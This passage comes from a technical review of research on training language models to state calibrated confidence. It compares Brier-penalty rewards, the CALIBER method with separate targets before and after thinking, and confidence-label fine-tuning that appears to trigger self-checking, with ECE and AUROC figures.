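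A side experiment by Damani and colleagues fits this explanation. They started with the model trained only on correctness, which stated nearly 100% confidence every time, and then rewarded only its confidence and the analysis before it. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but its AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for the model trained with the combined reward from the start.

Training may also discourage a model from varying the confidence it states. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out that a model is penalized for varying its number at random. If 60% is the right number and a model alternates between 50% and 70%, its average Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always stated 60%. This pushes the model to settle on one number for each answer, though different answers could still get different numbers. They found that models relied on only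 a few numbers even after training with a confidence reward. They instead compute confidence from the relative probability of two special tokens, which works well but is no longer stated confidence.

### Separate targets before and after thinking

In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues train a model to state its confidence before and after thinking, with a different target for each because the two estimate different things. The target before thinking is the share of the model's sampled responses to that question that were right. The target after thinking is 1 if that particular answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training rewards right answers and applies a Brier penalty to each stated confidence, with equal weight on the two penalties.

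The confidence a model states before thinking has to be trained in a separate phase. GRPO compares responses to the same question, and this first number has the same target in all of them. If the model also states similar numbers each time, the rewards are similar and it learns little from them. The rewards for correctness and for the second number, stated after thinking, vary much more and would dominate if everything were trained together.

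Damani and colleagues use the second target, so comparing the two methods shows the effect of the extra number. The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after thinking.

| Model and reward | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, Brier penalty after thinking | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
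| 30B, correctness only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B, Brier penalty after thinking | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE in every column, although the single penalty accounts for most of the improvement over correctness-only training. The maths figures are somewhat too favourable for all the methods, because the researchers used the same questions to choose which version of each model to report.

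Finlay and colleagues tested whether the choice of targets matters by swapping them. ECE was worse after the swap in all six comparisons on unfamiliar questions. However, the swapped 30B model had only 100 steps of training with all the rewards together, compared with 400 for CALIBER. The 7B comparison is fairer because both models had 100 steps. In that comparison, swapping raised ECE from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA and from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA, but slightly lowered it on maths.

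### Learning to check from confidence labels alone

The studies above test whether training a model to reason improves its stated confidence. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, found that training a model to state its confidence can also affect how it reasons. They fine-tuned two small chat models on GSM8K without reinforcement learning. For each problem, they sampled ten answers and used the share that were right as the confidence label. They trained the models only on this number, with no examples of good reasoning.

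After training, about 20% of Llama 3.2 3B's responses included self-checking, up from under 1.5%. Self-checking was more common, and responses were longer, when the model's confidence was low. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.207 to 0.057, and its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, rose from 0.506 to 0.813. Its accuracy rose only from 68.7% to 71.3%. On MATH-500, which it hadn't trained on, ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.178, though accuracy also rose by 15 percentage points.

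When the researchers used random labels instead, most of the extra length disappeared, so the model seems to have responded to the information about its ability in the original labels. ECE still fell to about 0.107, roughly half its original value. Some of the improvement in calibration therefore came from learning to state a wider range of numbers.

The result is from small models, and the clearest evidence of self-checking comes from only one of them. But the result shows that a chat model can learn to state its confidence fairly well on grade-school maths without training on long reasoning.

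### What counts as reasoning training?

The term "reasoning model" describes how a model responds, but models that fit it may have been trained differently. One may have been rewarded only for correct answers, another with a reward that also depended on its stated confidence, and a third fine-tuned on confidence labels. These differences can affect calibration more than whether the model reasons. Damani and colleagues' two HotpotQA models had the same base and almost the same accuracy, but their ECEs were 0.37 and 0.03.

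Developers seldom disclose which rewards they used to train their commercial models. If a reasoning model from one company states its confidence more accurately than a chat model from another, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is the reasoning or a reward for stating confidence accurately. Either could explain why o3 stated much lower confidence than o1 on the same questions. Even testing one model with thinking on and off can't fully separate the two effects, because the confidence reward might have applied only to responses with thinking.

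A better test would start from one base model and train four versions, one for each combination of long or short reasoning, with or without a reward for accurate confidence. It would show how much long reasoning helps by itself, and whether a chat model trained with the same confidence reward could do as well as a reasoning model.
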